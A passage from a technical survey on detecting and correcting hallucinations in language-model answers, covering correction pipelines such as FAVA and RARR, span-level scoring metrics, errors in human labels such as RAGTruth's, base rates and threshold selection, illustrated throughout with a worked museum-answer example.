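### Tagging and rewriting in one pass

FAVA and FRED find the errors and write the corrections in a single output. In FRED's format, the output for the museum answer would be:

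```
The museum opened in 1987 and drew
<numerical><mark>56,000</mark><delete>65,000</delete></numerical>
visitors in 2024.
<unverifiable>Most of them came from abroad.</unverifiable>
```

A program turns this into a clean answer by keeping the text in `mark` and dropping the text in `delete`. It also needs a rule for the second sentence, which has a tag but no replacement. FAVA's scheme is to delete the tagged text, while FRED leaves the choice open.

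Mishra and colleagues tested FAVA on biographies that other models had written. They scored each biography before and after correction with FActScore, which measures the share of its facts that a reliable source supports:

| Corrector | ChatGPT's biographies | Alpaca 13B's biographies | Alpaca 7B's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT | 58.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved documents | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
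| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

FAVA's edits raised the score of ChatGPT's biographies by 3.3 points, while ChatGPT's own edits lowered it by 8.1. FAVA had an advantage because it used five retrieved documents and ChatGPT had none, but ChatGPT still lowered the score by 4.0 when it was given documents. Mishra and colleagues found that ChatGPT flagged too many statements as contradictory or subjective. Both types of error are corrected by deleting the statement, so ChatGPT probably removed a good deal of correct text.

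Human reviewers checked the edits in 50 outputs from each system and judged 63.5% of FAVA's edits correct, compared with 17.2% for ChatGPT with documents. More than a third of FAVA's edits were wrong, even though the average score went up.

The evidence mattered about as much as the corrector. FAVA improved Alpaca 13B's biographies by 1.7 points when it used only the top search result and by 4.5 points when it used five. The gain rose to 7.6 points when those five always included the introduction of the Wikipedia article on the biography's subject.

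ChatGPT's poor result comes from a 2023 model, and newer general models correct far better. Tan and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with OpenAI's o3 on financial answers containing inserted errors. Three language models graded how well the corrected answers agreed with the source:

| Corrector | Graded by GPT-4 Turbo | Graded by o3-mini | Graded by Llama Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
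| o3 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 90.4 |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | 91.4 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.8 |

The fine-tuned Phi-4 was better than o3 at finding and classifying these errors, but not clearly better at correcting them. Its corrections scored 0.4 points higher than o3's when graded by GPT-4 Turbo, 4.4 points lower when graded by Llama Scout and 9.9 points lower when graded by o3-mini. The o3-mini scores may be biased towards o3, since both are OpenAI models. But o3 also led under Llama Scout, which Meta makes, and did not lead under GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model. On texts from FAVA's dataset, o3 led under all three graders, by 7.5 to 14.2 points.

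o3 was probably the better corrector overall, but the scores from these graders can't show by how much. Tan and colleagues suggest that o3 checks facts better but follows the tag format less consistently. A format mistake can lower a detection score even when the correction is right.

A one-pass corrector has to copy every correct word of the answer while deciding where each tag opens and closes. Wada and colleagues point out that one early mistake can spoil the tags in the rest of the output. In ZINA, their system for image captions, one model lists the errors, an ordinary program inserts the tags, and a second model reviews each error and writes the correction. This design should work equally well for text.

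They also warn that changing only the words a detector marked may not correct a sentence. If a detector marks "abroad" in the museum answer, deleting that word leaves "Most of them came from", so the corrector has to be able to change the rest of the claim.

### Separate steps for detection, repair and checking

A separate repair step makes it possible to compare several repairs of the same errors. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with answers from RAGTruth's test set:

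1. A detector based on Llama 2 13B read 2,700 answers and flagged 916.
2. A program split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, using fixed rules.
3. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged whether the source supported each claim. The team calculated a support score from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No":

$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

4. Claims scoring at least 0.5 stayed as they were. The other 3,014 went to repair.
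5. The team repaired these claims in three ways. One method deleted them all. Another replaced each claim with the most similar piece of source text, or deleted it if that failed the check in step 6. The last had a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite the claim, and fell back on source text and then deletion.
6. Before accepting new text, a program looked for numbers, dates and names that were not in the source, and Qwen2.5-32B scored the text again.

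One answer gave a date for a woman's arrest that was not in the source, along with the supported detail that she could face 15 years in prison. Deleting the claim removed both details. The other two methods removed only the date.

Three language models then judged whether each complete answer still contained a hallucination:

| | Unchanged | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
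| Text kept | 100% | 64% | About 75% | 80% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Hallucinated, according to Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinated, according to Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucinated, according to Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion left the fewest hallucinated answers and the least text, while rewriting left the most of both. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Deletion reduced the share of hallucinated answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen2.5-32B, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. Qwen had also chosen which claims to repair and approved the replacements, so its figure is probably too high.

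The judges also labelled too many answers as hallucinated. RAGTruth's annotators had found no hallucinations in some of the flagged answers. Before any repair, Qwen labelled only 26% of these answers as free of hallucinations, Llama 22% and Gemma 2%. The repaired answers are therefore probably better than the table suggests, and Gemma's verdicts are almost useless here.

The last method is called rewriting, but it deleted more than half of the 3,014 claims. The smaller model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and 913 passed the checks. The system replaced another 459 claims with source text and deleted the remaining 1,642.

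A repair could pass the checks without being sensible. In one restaurant description, the source-text method replaced a claim about the ambiance with a complaint about the menu. The source supports the complaint, and the study's measures still count it as kept content. Besides checking that the source supports a replacement, a method needs to check that the replacement is about the same subject as the original claim.

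The larger problem was false alarms. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 2,584 of the claims sent for repair to the human labels, and only 40% of these overlapped with a marked error. The step caught 86% of the claims annotators had marked. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise precision only to 46% and reduce recall to 79%. One cut-off also didn't suit every task, since it sent 50% of the claims in question answering to repair but only 34% in summaries.

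As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that the detector had wrongly flagged, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. The detector did not flag the other 1,581 clean answers, so the whole system edited about 8% of all clean answers. Some of those edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed.

The detector also missed 203 hallucinated answers, so no repair method could improve them. The detector came from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable output. A typical run would probably have passed on a noisier set of answers for repair.

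### Repeating the repair

A system can keep checking and rewriting an answer until the checker accepts every claim, but an accepted claim can still be wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1 mini compared each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1 mini rejected. Depending on the retrieval settings, 85% to 95% of the correction loops ended with the checker accepting the answer.

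A manual review of all 606 rejections from the first round found that only 45–51% were real hallucinations, depending on the retrieval setting. A doctor confirmed the ones labelled as real. Most of the other rejections were checker errors, and the rest involved claims based on other sources or on a different version of the guideline.

Correction still reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, and the rate of genuine errors in the final answers was 1.7%. But the correction itself introduced 35% of those errors. Each false alarm sends a correct claim to be rewritten, and the rewrite can make it wrong.

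More rounds of correction may add little. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a system in which a program chooses credit cards for a customer and a language model explains the choice. The model lists the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim, and fixed rules check them against the program's output. If a claim fails, the model gets the specific error message and one chance to repair the claim. The system then deletes any claim that still fails.

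With Claude Sonnet 4.6, one repair round raised the share of claims that passed from 52.1% to 54.3%. A second round added 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. But the average number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67, so the customer received less verified information. The share improved partly because the model made fewer claims.

Some failures were also false alarms that rewriting the facts could not fix. The rules compared numbers as text, so they rejected "2400.0" when the program's output had "2400.00". Because the fault may be in the checker, it is worth reading a sample of the claims that keep failing before adding repair rounds.

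One round of repair followed by a full check is a reasonable default. If a claim fails again, the system can delete it or pass it to a person.

### Measuring a correction

A corrector can change an answer for better or worse in four ways, and a single score tends to hide some of them:

- *errors fixed*: hallucinated claims that it replaces with supported ones or deletes
- *correct text damaged*: supported claims that it makes wrong
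- *new errors added*: hallucinated claims about matters that the original answer got right or didn't mention, or new inventions in place of old ones
- *content lost*: supported claims that it deletes

If each wrong claim in the corrected answer counts only once, as either damaged or new, the number of errors left is

$$E_{\text{after}} = E_{\text{before}} - \text{fixed} + \text{damaged} + \text{added}$$

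Content lost doesn't appear in the formula, so a measure that counts only errors can't detect it. The original museum answer has one supported claim, the opening year, and two hallucinated ones. Six possible corrections show what each count adds:

| Corrected answer | Errors fixed | Damaged | Added | Lost | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1987 and drew 56,000 visitors in 2024. | 1 replaced, 1 deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
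| The museum opened in 1987. | 2 deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| The museum opened in 1978 and drew 56,000 visitors in 2024. | 1 replaced, 1 deleted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| The museum opened in 1987 and drew 56,000 visitors in 2024. Most of them were local. | 1 replaced, 1 deleted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Entry is free. | 2 deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| (nothing) | 2 deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | No claims |

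The empty answer is perfectly faithful because it contains no claims that could lack support. "Entry is free" is also perfectly faithful, although it is unrelated to the original answer. Gao and colleagues note that an editor could reach full support by replacing the answer with any retrieved document. The second row shows why replacements and deletions need separate counts. Its answer has no errors and keeps every correct claim, but the reader no longer learns how many people visited.

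Systems that delete claims can come close to the empty answer in practice. *Conformal* filtering gives each claim a score and uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off, so that a target share of answers should contain no unsupported claims. Empty answers count as successes. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports what happened as the target rose, using Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require facts from several documents:

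| Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 90% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% | 91% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 87% |

At the 95% target, four out of five answers were empty. The remaining claims were no more reliable than at the 80% target, so most of the deletion did not help the reader. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested six combinations of models and datasets, including some with the much newer GPT-6 Luna. In those tests, higher targets did make more of the answers fully supported, but also left fewer claims and more empty answers.

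*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) therefore proposes reporting how many answers are not empty and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. The second measure also identifies answers that are supported but too vague to help.

RARR's solution was to measure how much of the original text survives. Its automatic preservation score for an original text $x$ and a corrected text $y$ is

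$$\text{Pres}(x, y) = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x, y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$$

$\text{Lev}(x, y)$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn $x$ into $y$. The overall result is the harmonic mean of the preservation score and the share of supported sentences. An empty answer has a preservation score of 0, so its overall result is also 0.

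The museum answer has 90 characters. Correcting it fully takes 33 character changes, 2 to fix the number and 31 to delete the second sentence, so preservation is 0.63. With full support, the overall result is 0.78. Fixing the number but keeping the unsupported sentence gives a preservation of 0.98, support of 0.5 and an overall result of 0.66. The measure ranks the two corrections in the right order, but it penalises the better one for deleting text that needed to be deleted. Counting how many *supported* claims are kept avoids this. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends reporting newly supported claims alongside the supported content that is kept.

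The test set should include clean answers, because any factual change to them is unnecessary at best. RARR made no edit to 90% of the passages that already had nearly full support. A corrector that often changes clean answers needs a more precise detector in front of it, or a rule that it may edit only the flagged claims.

Corrections are easier to score when the errors were inserted deliberately, because the original text is known, but a correction can be right without matching that text word for word. For natural errors, people have to compare the uncorrected answer, the corrected answer and the source. A language model can do some of this work if it is not the model that approved the corrections and if people have measured how often it flags correct text as wrong. The comparison should be made claim by claim, because a single verdict on the whole answer can't distinguish a corrector that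 fixed four out of five errors from one that fixed none.

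## Scoring detectors

A detector's score depends on the scoring rule as well as on the detector. Take the museum answer again:

> The museum opened in 1987 and drew 65,000 visitors in 2024. Most of them came from abroad.

The first error, "65,000", has 6 characters. The second is the whole last sentence, which has 30 with its full stop. Suppose a detector marks only "65,000 visitors", a span of 15 characters. It has found one of the two errors and marked one word too many. Five common rules give this output very different scores:

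| Rule | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 answer | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| Sentence F1 | 1 sentence | 0 | 1 sentence | 0.67 |
| Character F1 | 6 characters | 9 characters | 30 characters | 0.24 |
| Character intersection over union | 6 characters | 9 characters | 30 characters | 0.13 |
| Exact span F1 | 0 spans | 1 span | 2 spans | 0 |

The last four rows need only two formulas. $TP$ is the amount correctly marked, $FP$ the amount wrongly marked and $FN$ the amount missed:

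$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} \qquad \text{Intersection over union} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

This F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, written in terms of counts. Computed over characters, it is 12/51, or 0.24, while intersection over union is 6/45, or 0.13. Both use the same counts, so they always rank two outputs for the same answer in the same order. Intersection over union is lower than F1 unless both are 0 or both are 1, so a detector scored with it can look worse than one whose developers report F1.

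The scoring rule should match how the detector's output is used. Whole-answer verdicts suit a system that blocks answers, sentence scores suit a reviewer who rereads flagged sentences, and character scores suit a corrector that may edit only the marked text. Character scores give long errors much more weight than short ones, as do the rewards for RL4HS.

Testers also have to combine the results from many answers. Yu and colleagues add up the characters from all answers before calculating F1, so answers with long errors count the most. Testers can instead calculate F1 for each answer and take the average, but they then need a special rule for clean answers, which contain no errors. When the detector correctly marks nothing in a clean answer, the formula gives zero divided by zero. If testers count that as 1, a detector that never marks anything scores 0.80 on a test set in which 80% of the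 answers are clean. If they leave clean answers out, false alarms on those answers don't lower the score.

Precision and recall can show differences between detectors that F1 doesn't. On RAGTruth-Enhance, the larger of the two test sets that Yu and colleagues used, RT4CHART's character F1 was 0.475 and LettuceDetect's was 0.419. Of the text that LettuceDetect marked, 73% was hallucinated, compared with 40% for RT4CHART, which often marks whole sentences. But LettuceDetect found only 29% of the hallucinated text, compared with 59% for RT4CHART. An automatic corrector would therefore damage less correct text if it used LettuceDetect's marks, but a reviewer who wants to catch as many errors as possible would be better off with RT4CHART.

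### Where a span begins and ends

People who agree that an answer contains an error often mark different stretches of it. Belikova and Rykov measured how much this affects scores, using 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a test set that keeps each annotator's marks. Mu-SHROOM covers factual errors rather than faithfulness to a supplied source, but its annotators also have to choose where each error starts and ends. In 22.3% of the 6,280 pairs of annotators who marked different text in the same answer, both marked the same number of separate spans, and one person's marks lay entirely inside the other's.

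They then treated one annotator at a time as a detector and scored that person's marks against everyone else's. The narrow reference contained only the characters that most of the others had marked, while the broad one contained every character that at least one had marked.

| Metric | Narrow reference | Broad reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
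| Character intersection over union | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

A human annotator scored a character F1 of only 0.65 against the majority of the other annotators, so a detector with a similar score on similar data may be about as good as a person at placing boundaries. The human score for exact span F1 was only 0.29, so a detector score that looks poor on this measure may also be close to human level.

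DetEval-1D and CLEval-1D adapt methods used to score programs that find text in images. DetEval-1D normally accepts a match if the detector covers at least 80% of the true span and at least 40% of the text it marked falls inside that span. If the true span is "65,000" and the detector marks "65,000 visitors", the match just passes, since 6 of the 15 marked characters are in the true span. It would fail if the detector also marked the next word, "in". CLEval-1D counts the characters covered and subtracts a small penalty when a detector splits one error into several spans or merges several errors into one.

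Belikova and Rykov designed Span Coverage F1 for cases in which a detector marks a smaller part of the text than the annotator did. Let $P$ be the set of spans that the detector marks and $G$ the set of true spans. The metric is the harmonic mean of two shares:

$$P_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{spans in } P \text{ that lie entirely inside a span in } G}{\text{all spans in } P}$$

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{spans in } G \text{ that contain an entire span in } P}{\text{all spans in } G}$$

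If a detector marks "65,000" in the museum answer, $P_{\text{cov}}$ is 1, $R_{\text{cov}}$ is 1/2 and the score is 0.67. If it marks "65,000 visitors", the score is 0, because the extra word lies outside the true span. Character F1 falls only from 0.29 to 0.24. Such a strict penalty for extra text would greatly lower the scores of many LLM judges, which tend to mark too much.

The metric's main weakness is that it ignores how much of each error the detector marks. A detector could get a perfect score on the museum answer by marking only the "6" of "65,000" and the "M" of "Most". Belikova and Rykov tested this on Mu-SHROOM by marking one character per true span. This covered 3.1% of the hallucinated text and still scored 1.000, while intersection over union was 0.031. They recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a character score, which would be low for such a detector.

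### Detecting an error without locating it

A detector can be right that a text contains an error and still point to the wrong part. *MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by inserting one error into each of 300 medical statements. Its first measure, *hit@1*, is the share of statements in which the part a detector ranks most suspicious overlaps the error.

Larger parts are more likely to overlap the error by chance. If a statement has two sentences and one contains the error, picking a sentence at random gives a hit half the time. The researchers' main measure, the *lift*, therefore subtracts the expected result of a random choice from hit@1:

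$$\text{lift} = \text{hit@1} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{k_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of statements, $k_i$ is the number of parts the detector considers in statement $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of those parts that overlap the error.

| Detector | Part of the text | Hits | Hits by chance | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTriple | Subject, relation and object | 39.3% | 36.0% | 3.3 |
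| Comparison of each clause with the evidence | Clause | 62.0% | 41.7% | 20.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% | 12.6 |
| FAVA | Span | 55.3% | About 18.8% | 36.5 |

FAVA doesn't rank its spans, so it scores a hit if any span it marks overlaps the error. SelfCheckGPT has the most hits, but much of its success comes from working with whole sentences.

AdaTriple's lift is so small that it could be due to chance, even though its detection F1 of 0.609 was the second best of five detectors. AdaTriple breaks a statement into simple facts, such as "drug A, treats, disease B", and checks each one. Only 59% of the inserted errors appeared in any of the facts it extracted, so it couldn't point to the other 41%. This unfavorable result is more credible because the researchers who reported it also built AdaTriple.

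The detection and location scores are only loosely comparable, because the detection F1 comes from five other datasets. The overlap rule is also crude. A part counts as a hit if it shares just one word of at least four letters with the error, and numbers don't count. An error such as "65,000" contains no letters, so the benchmark would have to leave it out, as it did with five of the 300 statements. Anyone checking financial reports or medical doses needs a rule that includes numbers.

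### Scores for typed detection

In typed detection, a match requires the right type as well as the right location. Suppose the detector marks "65,000 visitors" but calls it an unsupported addition. Its character F1 is still 0.24 if types don't count, but 0 if they do. The wrong label also counts as two mistakes, a false alarm for unsupported additions and a miss for contradictions. Reporting both scores helps show how much of the loss comes from wrong types and how much from wrong locations.

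To get one number for all types, a tester can add up the counts first (*micro F1*) or calculate F1 for each type and take the average (*macro F1*). With $T$ types:

$$\text{Macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2\,TP_t}{2\,TP_t + FP_t + FN_t}$$

The choice matters most when some types are rare. Take an invented test set with 90 contradictions and 10 fabricated references:

| | Found | False alarms | Missed | F1 |
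|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 81 | 9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Fabricated references | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Micro | 83 | 17 | 17 | 0.83 |
| Macro | | | | 0.55 |

The micro score is a fair estimate of performance on data with the same mix of types, but it doesn't show that the detector is nearly useless for fabricated references. The macro score indicates a problem, though chance results on a type with only ten examples can change it a lot. A table with the number of examples and the precision and recall for each type is more useful than either average.

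Real detectors also catch some kinds of error better than others. RT4CHART's answer-level F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance was 0.845 for hallucinations in general but only 0.496 for contradictions. In the medical test, FAVA's marks overlapped about two thirds of the wrong entities and relations, but only one third of the invented facts.

"Macro F1" can also mean the average of the F1 scores for the two labels in binary detection. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way. The detector in the first section caught 15 of 20 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 10 of 80 clean ones. Its F1 is 0.67 for hallucinated answers and 0.90 for clean ones, so its macro F1 is 0.78. The detector therefore looks better on macro F1 than on the usual F1, which is the score for hallucinated answers alone.

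An average over several datasets, like an average over types, can hide large differences. In tests by Si and colleagues, the claim checker AlignScore averaged 75.6 across 12 datasets, but its scores ranged from 45.7 on summaries of CNN articles to 92.2 on another dataset. The average would therefore be a poor guide for anyone checking news summaries.

### Errors in the human labels

All of these scores depend on the human labels being right, and the labels are often wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues built FINAL from an older dataset in which people had described the errors in summaries. They had a language model suggest errors that the annotators might have missed, told it to suggest too many rather than too few, and reviewed the suggestions themselves. This raised the number of labelled errors from 1,627 to 2,131 (31%). Of 500 summaries labelled clean, 128 contained errors. The team also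 removed summaries when it couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right, which left 284 of the 500 as clean examples.

Missing labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose the annotator of the museum answer marks "65,000" but overlooks the last sentence:

| What the detector marks | Character F1 with both errors labelled | Character F1 with only "65,000" labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors | 1.00 | 0.29 |
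| Only "65,000" | 0.29 | 1.00 |

When the annotator has failed to label the hallucinated last sentence, a detector that correctly marks it is scored as having 30 characters of false alarm, while a detector that also misses it gets a perfect score.

RAGTruth, which many teams use for both training and testing, has this problem on a large scale. Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually called RAGTruth++, contains new labels for 408 of RAGTruth's test answers. Yu and colleagues report that two annotators reviewed the answers independently and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. If the 865 include all of the original 86, a perfect detector would have scored about 10% span precision under the old labels.

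Detectors trained on RAGTruth have probably learned to miss the errors that its annotators missed. On RAGTruth++, 91% of the text that LettuceDetect marked was hallucinated, but it marked only 13.5% of the hallucinated text.

Yu and colleagues created RAGTruth-Enhance by rechecking all 2,675 test answers with a language model. Two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 answers on which the model disagreed with the original labels. They found errors in 676 answers that previously had none marked. In one, the source reports 100 sick people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the answer says "100 passengers and 5 crew". The new labels mark 1.68 times as many answers as hallucinated and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans.

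Part of this increase probably comes from a stricter standard. Unsupported generalisations are the largest group of new spans, at 39%. For example, one answer calls a country a "common route" to another, but the source only describes it as the easiest place to enter from. Careful annotators could disagree about that. The researchers also developed RT4CHART, which marks text generously and so benefits from generous labelling.

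### When annotators flag correct text

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. Seo and colleagues studied claims from 14 test sets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. They first removed about 42% of the claims because a language model judged them impossible to check as written. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it's unclear what "this" refers to. From the final sample of 1,749 claims, they selected 344. For each of these, at least one of four language models had disagreed with the human label and given reasons that three LLM judges accepted.

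Pairs of researchers then reviewed these 344 claims. They found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, while the models were wrong about the other 68. In summaries of CNN articles, the number of supported claims rose from 47 to 62, because annotators had rejected claims that the articles did support. Some ambiguous claims depended on outside knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" means Manchester United, and others on how much rounding to allow.

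Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of detectors. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth out of nine, even though its macro F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4. Part of MiniCheck's earlier lead over o1 came from matching the original labels on ambiguous claims, where it scored 30.9 and o1 scored 9.4.

The selection method probably exaggerates this change. If all four language models agreed with a wrong label, nobody reviewed the claim and the label stayed wrong, even if MiniCheck disagreed with it. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other language models are likely to make similar judgements. FINAL and RAGTruth-Enhance have the same weakness, because people mostly reviewed errors that a model had suggested. A team can estimate how many errors were missed by having people check a random sample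 of the remaining labels. Yu and colleagues did this for 70 answers and found that more than 98% of the labels were right.

### What careful labels require

TRIVIA+ shows how hard it is to label answers correctly the first time when their sources are long. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes how 3,224 answers were collected from three models, which wrote them from supplied passages. The passages average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000, compared with an average of 1,300 for RAGTruth's questions. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time.

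The team therefore collected several labels for each sentence. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, and if they disagreed, up to four more people labelled it. The team then removed several of the weaker annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers. An answer counts as hallucinated if any of its sentences does, so longer clean answers are more likely to be mislabelled. If annotators wrongly rejected 2% of supported sentences at random, about 18% of clean ten-sentence answers would be labelled as hallucinated.

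Using a language model to label the test set is cheaper, but it can make a similar detector look far better than it is. In one comparison, an LLM judge scored an F1 of 0.69 against TRIVIA+'s human labels. It scored 0.93 against labels from another judge with the same basic prompt, even though about a quarter of those labels were wrong. The two judges made many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as a success. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random instead lowered the F1 to 0.61.

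Labeling answers by the words they share with a reference answer takes even fewer resources. Valjakka and colleagues reviewed studies that call an answer correct if this overlap is high enough. One study uses a minimum overlap of 0.3 and others use 0.5, so an answer that scores 0.4 would be labeled correct in one study and hallucinated in another.

In their own tests, word-overlap measures and LLM judges agreed with a human annotator much less than two human annotators agreed with each other. The two people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on 300 answers. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that they would reach by chance:

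$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two people each flag 20% of answers at random, they will agree on about 68% of them. If they instead agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.69. Plain agreement can therefore be high by chance when most answers are clean, so a test set should come with kappa as well.

### The base rate

The share of answers that are hallucinated is called the *base rate*. A detector's precision depends heavily on it. If $r$ is recall, $f$ is the share of clean answers wrongly flagged and $b$ is the base rate, then

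$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test set of 1,000 answers, half of them hallucinated, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 50, so its precision is 90%. In a live system where 5% of answers are hallucinated, it catches 45 of the 50 hallucinated answers in every 1,000 but also flags 95 of the 950 clean ones. Its precision falls to 45 out of 140, or 32%, because hallucinated answers are rarer.

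| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 90% |
| 35% | 83% | 0.86 | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 0.78 | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.47 | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.15 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision with the same recall when 5% of answers contain hallucinated claims, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of clean answers. Very few published evaluations have enough clean answers to measure a rate that low accurately.

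Most test sets contain a much larger share of hallucinated answers than a good live system produces. Chen and colleagues list shares of 50% for HaluEval's questions, 29% for RAGTruth's and 35% for TRIVIA+. They deliberately raised the share in TRIVIA+ by keeping only questions for which the largest model's answer had few words in common with the reference answer. This gave the annotators more errors to label for the same effort, but it means the 35% can't be used to estimate how often models hallucinate.

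A team can put its own base rate into the formula to estimate precision in use. If it doesn't know the base rate, it can work backwards from the share of answers flagged, $q$:

$$b = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

If the example detector flags 14% of live answers, the estimated base rate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. Both calculations assume that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in use as in the test. If live errors are subtler than the ones in the test set, recall will be lower and both estimates will be wrong.

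### Setting a threshold

Many detectors return a score, and a threshold determines which scores lead to a flag. Published default thresholds are only a starting point. HHEM had a recall of only 27% when Yu and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth++, probably in part because they used the threshold of 0.5 that Vectara recommends. HHEM flags answers that score below the threshold, so a higher threshold could have caught more errors.

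It is better to choose the threshold on natural data, meaning real answers from the system that the detector will check:

1. Draw answers at random from real use, and save the source that the model received with each one. At a base rate of 5%, 1,000 answers will contain about 50 hallucinated ones.
2. Have two people label each answer without seeing the detector's score, and a third settle disagreements. Keep ambiguous answers in a separate group, and report the results with and without them.
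3. Run the detector and count the errors caught, false alarms and misses at a range of thresholds.
4. Decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more error, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.
5. Measure the final precision and recall on answers that played no part in choosing the threshold.

If labelling 1,000 answers is too much work, the team can label all the answers with suspicious scores and a random tenth of the rest, counting each answer from the random tenth ten times. This makes the recall estimate less certain, because one extra error in the random tenth counts as ten misses.

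Here are invented results for a detector on 1,000 live answers, 50 of them hallucinated. Higher scores are more suspicious, and the last column treats a missed error as ten times as costly as a false alarm:

| Threshold | Flagged | Errors caught | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 45 | 32% | 90% | 0.47 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 80% | 0.62 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 32 | 71% | 64% | 0.67 | 193 |
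| 0.9 | 20 | 17 | 85% | 34% | 0.49 | 333 |

F1 is highest at 0.7, but that setting misses 18 of the 50 errors. The combined penalty for missed errors and false alarms is lowest at 0.5. If a missed error were penalized twenty times as heavily as a false alarm, 0.3 would be best. A team that can review only 50 flagged answers would have to use 0.7 or hire more reviewers.

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 can also make a detector flag far too many answers. Chen and colleagues chose SelfCheckGPT's threshold this way, and one version had 94% recall and 21% precision on RAGTruth's questions. Together with its 36% accuracy, those figures imply that it flagged about 80% of all answers.

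The fifth step prevents the team from choosing a threshold that works by luck on one set of answers. Valjakka and colleagues report results for the threshold that does best on the full test set, but treat them as an optimistic upper limit. For their main estimate, they split the data into three parts, choose the threshold on two and test it on the third, then repeat this until each part has been used for testing. This works well for small samples because every answer contributes to the final result. Answers based on the same document should stay in the same part.

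Even then, 50 hallucinated answers give only a rough estimate. If the detector catches 45 of them, its true recall could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The team also needs to label a new sample whenever it changes the answering model, the search program or the document collection, since any of these changes can affect the base rate and the kinds of error.

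## Testing on errors that models make by themselves

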